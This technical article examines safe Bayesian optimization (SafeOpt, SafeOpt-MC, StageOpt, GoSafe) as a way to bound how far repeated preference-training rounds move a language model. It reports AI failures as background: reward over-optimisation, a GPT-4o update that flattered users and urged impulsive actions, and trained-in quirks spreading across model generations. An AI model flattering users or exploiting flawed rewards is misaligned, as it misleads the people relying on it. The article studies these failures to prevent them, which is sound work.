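# Using safe Bayesian optimization to limit how far repeated preference training moves a language model

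## Preference training in rounds and the problem of how far each round moves the model

Preference training adjusts a language model toward the answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually train in rounds, collecting preferences, updating the model, putting the new version in front of users or paid annotators, and starting again. Each round changes behavior across far more prompts than anyone can inspect, and a round that improves the average answer can still lead to behavior that nobody has checked.

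### One round, step by step

A policy is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model answers by sampling from this distribution. The basic unit of feedback is the pairwise comparison, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a utility $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference:

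$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

Two responses with equal utility each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose utility is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose utility is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Because the predictions depend only on the difference, adding ten to the utility of every response doesn't change them. Comparisons can therefore show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good enough.

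A reward model is a second network, usually a language model with a single numerical output, which developers fit so that its scores reproduce the annotators' choices under this formula. It can then score far more responses than people could read. With these pieces, a round runs roughly as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it out:

1. The current policy generates two responses to each of a set of prompts.
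2. Annotators mark the response they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the marked pairs.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm has the policy write fresh responses, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier.

What comes out is a candidate policy, which the developers test before deciding whether to use it.

The fourth step has a weakness. The reward model has seen only responses from the earlier policy, and its scores become less trustworthy as the new policy moves away from them. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for its distance from a reference policy, often the one that entered the round. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

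$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In words: draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of how much likelier each has become, and average. The result is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new policy gives one of them 90%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The usual training objective is then

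$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the expression above assigns each response its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log of the likelihood ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

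Iterative DPO repeats DPO training with fresh preference pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version that brings back a preference model. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs.

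### Why repeating a round differs from training once

A single run of preference training uses comparisons collected before it began. In each later round, the policy trained in the previous round generates the responses to be compared, so each update affects the data used for the next.

This often helps, because fresh comparisons cover the region the policy has just moved into, where the old reward model was extrapolating. Zhang and colleagues tested one-off and iterative DPO with the same initial preference data on models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The iterative version did better at both sizes, partly because it used a separate preference model. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds on a much smaller model, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. When they pooled the comparisons from all rounds, the learned reward steadily came closer to the simulated annotators'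 judgment, though the gains flattened after the third round and some over-fitting to the reward remained at the end. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a social chat model in production at Meta. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised user engagement in week-long controlled tests.

The same loop can also carry mistakes forward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that if annotators slightly favor responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns that bias. Optimization then makes agreement with false beliefs more common whenever agreeing responses have higher reward among the original policy's own outputs. The relevant comparison is between average rewards when optimization is gentle and between the upper tails of reward when it is strong.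 The theorem concerns the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, so the penalty affects the size of the shift but does not remove its cause.

Selecting responses to train on also introduces errors. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that, in mathematical reasoning, drawing more responses per prompt makes an imperfect checker more likely to accept a wrong one, and iterative DPO then trains the model to imitate it.

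If the damaged policy also becomes the next round's reference, the penalty then keeps the model close to that damaged policy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, flipped 10% of the preference labels while training a model of 3 billion parameters. Standard iterative DPO performed best in the second of three rounds and worse in the third. This evidence covers only one small model and three rounds, and it comes from a paper that proposes a remedy for this decline.

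Whether errors build up in general is less clear. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted traits such as superstitious optimism in models and repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. With supervised training, the traits mostly faded or stayed level; in the experiments on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed growth. With DPO, the traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model, in some runs until they saturated. Restarting every cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this growth. In the DPO experiment, the preferred response always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a consistent bias over several rounds, and provides little evidence about how often real annotators introduce one.

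Version 12 of Meta's chat model illustrates what can happen when a training round moves a model too far. The reward model scored the new version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy to where the reward model was unreliable, and from then on they kept the reward-model win rate below 65%. They arrived at this sensible cap by comparing releases that had worked with one that had not.

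### Two cases from OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each with new post-training. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable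 answers.

The checks before release missed the sycophancy for different reasons. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway based on the user data.

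The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had an earlier version with tolerable behavior. How much each change contributed to the behavior remains unclear, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

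A stranger case, with better figures, spans several generations of OpenAI's models. The company first saw it clearly in November 2025, when the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit kept growing. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced it to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

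The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, and answers containing them ended up in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding agent. The goblins were harmless, but a worse habit could spread the same way, from a slightly wrong reward into the next model's training data.

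### Distance moved and requirements met

Neither account of the GPT-4o update reports how far it moved the policy, and a figure would not have settled much, because KL divergence doesn't measure whether a policy's behavior still meets a requirement. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous response to some prompt with probability 0.1% and the candidate policy gives it with probability 2%, with all other responses keeping their relative proportions. The dangerous response is now twenty times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.04 nats. A candidate that opens every answer with a harmless greeting the reference policy used one time in a thousand has moved 6.9 nats.

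*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats harmlessness as a constraint on training, separate from helpfulness. Annotators judged the two qualities independently. A reward model learned from the helpfulness judgments and a cost model from the harmlessness judgments, and training maximized expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Three rounds on Alpaca-7B, an early open model, improved both qualities in human ratings. The method enforces the limit through a penalty weight that adjusts as the expected cost changes, so it reacts to violations during training but does not rule them out. This matters in repeated training because intermediate policies write the responses that annotators read, and some of those policies reach users.

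The constraint margin expresses the same requirement as a single number, the policy's safety value minus the required threshold, so a negative margin means a violation. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked this margin while training a language model. With no constraint, helpfulness rose quickly and the margin fell to about −0.9. With a method that adjusts a penalty weight during training, as Dai and colleagues' does, 43.5% of the policies along the way had a negative estimated margin.

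### The borrowed idea

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning systems, such as robots, in which a bad trial can do damage. It starts from settings known to satisfy a constraint, estimates the constraint's value at other settings and how uncertain each estimate is, and tries a new setting only if even the pessimistic end of the estimate is acceptable. SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm of this kind. In preference training, the current policy would be the safe starting point, a candidate policy would be a new setting, and the constraint might be a ceiling on the rate of sycophantic answers. How far a round may move the model would then depend on evidence about its behavior, rather than on a hand-picked coefficient as with a KL penalty.

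Direct evidence that this works for language models is recent and small in scale. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have run SafeOpt itself on a language model's weights. The closest work is the November 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, which applies the same principle with a different algorithm. They froze a model with 3 billion parameters and trained an attached adapter with eight parameters, using simulated judges and three random seeds. Every policy they ran had a positive estimated margin, and the lowest among the successive training policies was +0.025. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the method that repeatedly exceeded the safety limit.

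## How SafeOpt grows a safe set and what it guarantees

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm designed for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Nobody knows at the start which settings keep the result above the required threshold, so the algorithm has to learn this using only safe trials. It combines a statistical estimate of the unknown function relating settings to results with a limit on how fast that function can change.

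### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

Suppose an unknown function $f$ gives each setting $x$ a value, and each trial returns that value plus random noise. A Gaussian process uses a few trials to produce an estimate and an uncertainty at every setting, including untried ones. The user first chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two settings vary together. With the usual kernels, nearby settings have nearly the same value, and the values at distant settings are almost unrelated.

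After $n$ measurements, collected in a vector $\mathbf{y}$, the estimate $\mu_n$ and the variance $s_n^2$ at any setting are

$$\mu_n(x)=\mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s_n^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured settings, $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the kernel values between pairs of measured settings, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance starts at the prior variance, $k(x,x)$, and shrinks most near the measured settings.

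For example, suppose the function has mean 0 and variance 1 before any data, the noise variance is 0.25, and one trial returns a value of 2. At the measured setting, the estimate is 1.6, slightly closer to zero than the measurement because of the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.45. At a neighbor whose covariance with the measured setting is 0.5, the estimate is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.89. Subtracting two standard deviations gives lower bounds of about 0.7 and −1.0, so with a threshold of zero, the measured setting passes and its neighbor fails. Repeating the trial would help little, because even if the user knew that the true value at the measured setting was exactly 2, the neighbor's lower bound would still be about −0.7. Since only settings close to the data can be confidently judged safe, the search has to move outward in short steps.

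SafeOpt uses the interval

$$Q_t(x)=\big[\mu_{t-1}(x)-\beta_t^{1/2}s_{t-1}(x),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t^{1/2}s_{t-1}(x)\big]$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the interval is at trial $t$.

### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, a noise level, a threshold $h$, a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a seed set. The seed set is indispensable, because before any data the usual kernels give every setting the same estimate and the same uncertainty, and nothing marks one of them as safe. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

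1. It intersects the newest interval at each setting with all the earlier ones. Lower bounds $\ell_t(x)$ can therefore only rise and upper bounds $u_t(x)$ can only fall.
2. It extends the safe set. A setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ already in the safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
3. It finds the expanders, the safe settings $x$ for which $u_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$ holds for at least one $x'$ outside the safe set.
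4. It finds the possible maximizers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
5. Among the expanders and possible maximizers, it tries the setting with the widest interval, records the result and updates the Gaussian process.

Step 2 takes the lowest plausible value at $x$ and subtracts the largest possible drop between $x$ and $x'$. If the result still reaches the threshold, $x'$ is safe. Step 3 uses nearly the same formula with the highest plausible value instead, but only to choose where to measure next, never to certify a point as safe.

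Picking the setting with the widest interval helps both to grow the safe set and to find the best setting in it. Measuring an expander either raises its lower bound, which may add new settings to the safe set, or lowers its upper bound until it no longer counts as an expander. Measuring a possible maximizer shows whether it is the best. The safe set often stays the same for several trials, then grows once there is enough evidence. The user can stop when every remaining interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$, and take the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

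### Moving part of the way to a candidate policy

Let $x$ be the fraction moved from the current policy, at $x=0$, to a candidate policy, at $x=1$. Let $f$ be the constraint margin, so that $h=0$, and let $L=1.5$. The list of settings runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each lower bound then certifies everything within a distance of the bound divided by 1.5:

| Measured at $x$ | Lower bound on the margin | Distance covered | Safe set extends to |
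|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The steps get smaller as the safety margin shrinks. With a fixed step of 0.20, the first two steps would have stayed within the certified safe set, but the third would have moved the policy outside it, to 0.60.

If the upper bound at 0.42 is 0.09, SafeOpt could at best certify settings up to 0.48, so 0.42 is an expander and worth measuring again. If further trials lower the upper bound to 0.04, that limit drops to just under 0.45, which adds no setting on the list, and 0.42 stops being an expander.

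How much SafeOpt certifies as safe depends heavily on $L$. The first bound would have certified everything up to 0.60 with $L=0.5$, but only up to 0.05 with $L=6$. The user has to choose $L$ before the search, usually without being able to check it.

Now suppose the true margin falls below zero just past 0.45, stays negative until 0.70 and then recovers, and the most helpful safe policy is at 0.85. SafeOpt never reaches that policy because it can't certify any point across the gap. To certify 0.70 from $x=0.42$, it would need a lower bound on the margin of $1.5 \times 0.28 = 0.42$. But the margin is zero at 0.45 and changes by at most 1.5 per unit of distance, so it can't exceed 0.045 at $x=0.42$. Starting from $x=0$ doesn't help either, since SafeOpt would need a margin of 1.05 there and $L$ allows at most 0.675.

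The same holds for any unsafe setting $z$ and safe setting $x$. The Lipschitz condition gives $f(x)\le f(z)+L\,d(x,z)<h+L\,d(x,z)$, so even a perfect measurement at $x$ can't certify $z$. It can't certify settings directly behind $z$ either, because they are farther from $x$. With two or more parameters, the search can sometimes go around an unsafe area, but it can't enter a safe region that unsafe settings completely surround.

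### The theorem

Sui and colleagues prove their result under these assumptions:

- Every setting in the seed set is safe, and there is at least one.
- The function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.
- Its squared RKHS norm is at most $B$. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the collection of functions that the chosen kernel can build, and the norm measures how irregular a function is by that kernel's standard.
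- The noise averages zero given everything that came before, and never exceeds a fixed size.

The confidence width must then follow

$$\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure and $\gamma_t$ is the information gain, the most that $t$ measurements can reveal about the function. For common kernels $\gamma_t$ grows more slowly than the number of measurements, though it grows faster when there are more parameters.

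Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, two things hold together. Every setting the algorithm tries is safe, from the first trial on. And after $t^*$ trials, the setting with the highest lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the safely reachable set. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ge\frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}$$

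where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ counts the settings that the search could reach from the seed set $S_0$ with perfect measurements.

If every interval contains the true value, then every certified $x'$ is safe, because $f(x)\ge\ell_t(x)$ and the Lipschitz condition gives $f(x')\ge\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. The probability $\delta$ applies to the entire run, so it doesn't add up from trial to trial.

Near-optimality is harder to prove. While the safe set stays the same, no new expanders or possible maximizers can appear, and repeated measurement narrows the widest interval among the existing ones. Once that interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next evaluation enlarges the safe set or the set already contains every reachable setting. The safe set can grow at most once per reachable setting, so the number of reachable settings appears in the bound.

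These guarantees require very wide confidence intervals. With ten trials, $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and an information gain of 5, the formula requires an interval of about 470 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and hardly any setting would pass as safe with an interval that wide. Later analyses greatly reduced this number. Many practitioners set the width to two or three standard deviations instead, which voids the guarantee, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out.

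### Near-optimal among what the search can reach

The theorem compares SafeOpt with the best setting that any equally careful search could certify. Sui and colleagues define this benchmark by asking what one step could add to a set $S$ if the searcher knew $f$ on $S$ to within $\varepsilon$:

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x : \text{some } x'\in S \text{ satisfies } f(x')-\varepsilon-L\,d(x',x)\ge h\}$$

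Repeating this step from the seed set until the set stops growing gives the safely reachable set, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The benchmark is the highest value of $f$ on this set.

In the example above, that means the best policy at or below 0.45. Missing the better policy at 0.85 isn't a failure of the algorithm, because no searcher with the same measurements and the same $L$ could justify calling it safe. The seed set therefore determines much of the outcome before the first trial. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) includes a proposition that, however many trials it runs, SafeOpt can discover the best safe setting only if that setting could already have been discovered from the seed set.

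### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two related algorithms. GP-UCB, a standard form of Bayesian optimization, always tries the setting with the highest upper bound, regardless of safety. Safe-UCB uses the same rule but only considers settings in the certified set.

The first experiments used artificial functions that met the assumptions exactly. There were 100 functions, drawn from a Gaussian process on a grid of 50 by 50 points, with 100 random safe seeds for each. Over 100 trials, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely went below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so regularly. SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because it didn't seek out low-value settings at the edge of the safe set, which can lead to better ones. GP-UCB found higher values than either because it could also evaluate unsafe settings.

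A second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 943 users and 1,682 films. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one user, who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below the threshold. The third test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. The aim was to produce strong muscle activity, and a weak response counted as unsafe. In both datasets, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable options and only rarely chose an unsafe one.

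Both experiments replayed existing data, so no user or animal was at risk. On these datasets, the points Safe-UCB tried had about the same average value as those SafeOpt tried. The clear advantage over GP-UCB came from the certified set, which both safe methods use.

### Separate constraints and the quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause ran the first trials on a physical machine soon after. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), they tuned two parameters of the controller that holds a small four-rotor drone in position. Some of the 10,000 possible combinations were certain to cause a crash. Starting from a sluggish but stable controller, the algorithm found a fast and smooth one in 30 flights, none of which fell below the performance threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the combination whose performance was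 most uncertain, which makes the drone unstable.

The flights also showed that the threshold must be lower than the starting controller's performance. If the two are equal, no neighbor ever qualifies, because under the rule in step 2 a lower bound of exactly $h$ covers a distance of zero. Likewise, a search that begins from a language model's current policy needs that policy to satisfy the constraint by some margin.

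The original SafeOpt uses one function as both the objective and the safety measure. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates them in an algorithm called SafeOpt-MC. It models the performance $f$ and any number of safety functions $g_1,\dots,g_q$, and certifies a setting only if it passes the test for every $g_i$. Each test may rely on a different safe neighbor. The algorithm then tries the expander or possible maximizer with the widest interval for any of the functions. Preference training would need this separation because helpfulness and harmlessness are different quantities.

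Two drone experiments show why it helps to constrain safety separately from performance. The task was to move one meter sideways as quickly and accurately as possible, again with two parameters to tune. With a constraint on performance alone, the algorithm tried increasingly aggressive controllers, which amplified the measurement noise, until the drone had a serious crash and the experiment ended. With an added limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, the search stopped expanding before it broke either constraint, and it still found a better controller than the one it started with. The guarantee covers only the functions that someone has chosen to measure. OpenAI's evaluations missed the sycophancy in a GPT-4o update for a similar reason, because they did not measure sycophancy.

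SafeOpt-MC also comes with a much narrower interval. Its half-width, in standard deviations, is

$$\beta_n^{1/2}=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{(n-1)(q+1)}+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $B$ now bounds the norm itself and the information gain counts the measurements of all $q+1$ functions. With $B=1$, noise of 0.1 and the same information gain and $\delta$ as before, this comes to about 2.2, down from 470. In the flights themselves the researchers fixed the value at 2.

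Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose, and instead certified any setting whose own lower bounds meet the thresholds. This variant remains safe under the same assumptions about the Gaussian process, but they could no longer show that it explores every setting it could safely reach. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for a related algorithm, which measures distance with the kernel and uses the function's RKHS norm where SafeOpt uses $L$.

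In a last series of flights, the drone first followed a circle at one meter per second. The algorithm then used what it had learned to find safe settings at higher speeds, up to 1.8 meters per second. Above that speed, the drone could no longer stay close enough to the path. The theory behind this extension to changing conditions, such as speed, assumes that at least one safe setting is already known for each condition.

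SafeOpt-MC is still in use. For example, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on it to tune communication networks. But *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes that its successes have been on problems with few parameters. The method also usually ignores the sequence of states and actions within each trial.

### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, which separates these into two stages. The first stage measures only expanders, using SafeOpt's certification rule, until their intervals are narrower than a chosen threshold. The second stage runs an ordinary optimization method, such as GP-UCB, inside the resulting safe set.

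Using two stages suits problems in which safety and usefulness have different units. SafeOpt-MC compares the widths of their confidence intervals directly, so a function with large values can dominate the choice of trials unless the user rescales it. The two stages can also use different kinds of measurement. For example, a physician might first ask only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and later test whether it works.

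Each stage has its own theorem. The first guarantees that trials are safe and that the safe set expands fully to within $\varepsilon$. The second guarantees a near-optimal setting within the expanded set. The confidence interval is narrower again, with a half-width of $B+\sigma\sqrt{2(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta))}$ standard deviations, or about 1.4 with the numbers used above.

On artificial functions, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The safety functions in these tests varied only a tenth as much as the objective, which may have put SafeOpt at a disadvantage. The researchers also used a version of StageOpt that learns usefulness from comparisons to search for spinal stimulation that would improve the grip of a patient paralyzed in all four limbs. In 564 trials over ten weeks, none of the stimulation patterns was unsafe, and after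 about 400 trials the results exceeded the physicians' best choice. However, the study had only one patient, and the model assumed that the patient's response to stimulation didn't change over the ten weeks.

The same assumption would fit preference training poorly. A long first stage spent finding out what is safe delays any improvement in helpfulness, and users' prompts may have shifted by the time the second stage begins.

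### Reaching a safe region beyond a gap

Like SafeOpt, StageOpt is confined to the safely reachable set. The simplest way to explore safe regions separated by a gap is to start with a seed set that has a member on each side, but this requires already knowing a safe setting on the far side. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) instead uses data from a related task, such as a simulation in which failures do no harm. If the simulated and real functions rise and fall together, plentiful simulated data can give the model confident predictions about a distant region before any real trial there. In the paper's experiments, this let the search explore several separate safe regions and needed less data. The predictions are only as reliable as the assumed link between the two tasks.

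GoSafe crosses the gap by testing settings that it has not certified, and stopping the test in time. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, relied on the fact that a robot's failures take a moment to develop. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position.
2. It learns from which other positions and speeds of the robot a known controller can still keep it safe.
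3. It tries uncertified controllers anywhere on the list while watching the robot. If the robot nears the edge of the conditions mapped in the second stage, a backup controller takes over.

A controller that completes its run without a takeover joins the safe set, and SafeOpt then explores the region around it. GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It also finds the best safe controller overall, as long as that controller never brings the robot to the edge of the mapped conditions.

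In tests on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright, GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than SafeOpt could reach, and the pole never fell. A method that only discourages violations found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Avoiding failures took GoSafe many more trials, including 100 in the second stage alone.

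Mapping the conditions in advance becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the robot's state. GoSafeOpt, the successor by Sukhija and colleagues, instead records the states that the robot passes through during safe runs. The controller that was active in a recorded state can serve as a backup from that state. In a simulated robot arm with six state variables, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region that SafeOpt missed. On average over 20 runs, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt.

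All this depends on conditions that Sukhija and colleagues spell out. The algorithm must observe the system's state at short intervals, and the next state must depend only on the current state and the controller. The state must move only a limited distance between observations. The constraint must apply to the worst moment of a run, such as the closest approach to an obstacle. A limit on a total that builds up during the run doesn't qualify, because the total can exceed the limit even when each part is acceptable.

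A language model meets some of these conditions. The text written so far can serve as the state, and a developer can inspect it after every word. But a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it is hard to bound how much a response can change between two checks. A limit on the rate of sycophantic answers applies to an average over many conversations, which is closer to a running total than to a worst moment. The backup also has to act before harm occurs, whereas OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o only after users had read the flattering answers.

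## Choosing the search space, the constraint and the starting point

Tuning a drone controller means choosing two numbers and measuring the result with sensors. With a language model, the developer first has to decide what counts as a setting, how to measure the distance between two settings, which quantity must stay above the threshold and which policy to start from. The choice of distance measure matters a lot because the same constraint margin can be enough to certify a useful step as safe under one measure but only a negligible step under another.

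### What counts as one setting

The most direct search space is the full set of weights. It includes every policy that training could produce, but it has billions of dimensions, and moves of equal length are not equally risky. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the effect of changing a weight from the size of the change and the gradient of expected safety with respect to that weight. Freezing the weights that matter for safety and training the rest may be difficult because those weights are hard to identify consistently. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) compared four methods of finding them and reports that the regions identified from different datasets were highly fragmented, with overlaps that failed to converge.

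An adapter is a much smaller search space. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), RLHF through such an adapter matched or slightly outperformed training all the weights of LLaMA-7B. Even the smallest standard LoRA has about 3 million parameters on a model of 8 billion, though. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank it further with a method called TinyLoRA:

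$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the leading singular directions of the frozen matrix $W$, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Across six math benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to human preferences. A small adapter also helps with guarantees. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because standard LoRA has too many parameters to give informative bounds.

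The choice of directions matters as much as their number. Chen and colleagues, who trained eight parameters, also tried an adapter built from singular directions of the weights. It changed almost every response but hardly affected helpfulness or harmlessness. They therefore computed two directions from data, one from the difference between unsafe and safe responses in 256 pairs, and the other from the difference between more and less helpful responses in 256 pairs where both were safe. An adapter built from these directions lets the search change helpfulness and harmlessness, but it can't reach improvements that lie in other directions.

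The worked example above searches only over the fraction moved between two checkpoints, which makes the search one-dimensional. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) gives some support for this choice. It found that models safety-tuned by different methods are linearly connected, meaning that the straight path between their weights stays within one region of low loss. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) searched such a path for each of six models. It looked for the largest step toward an adversarially trained version that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the original, and chose fractions between 0.1 and 0.5. The weakness of this approach is that the candidate checkpoint determines the path, so if its gains in helpfulness come with new failures, every point on the path may mix the two.

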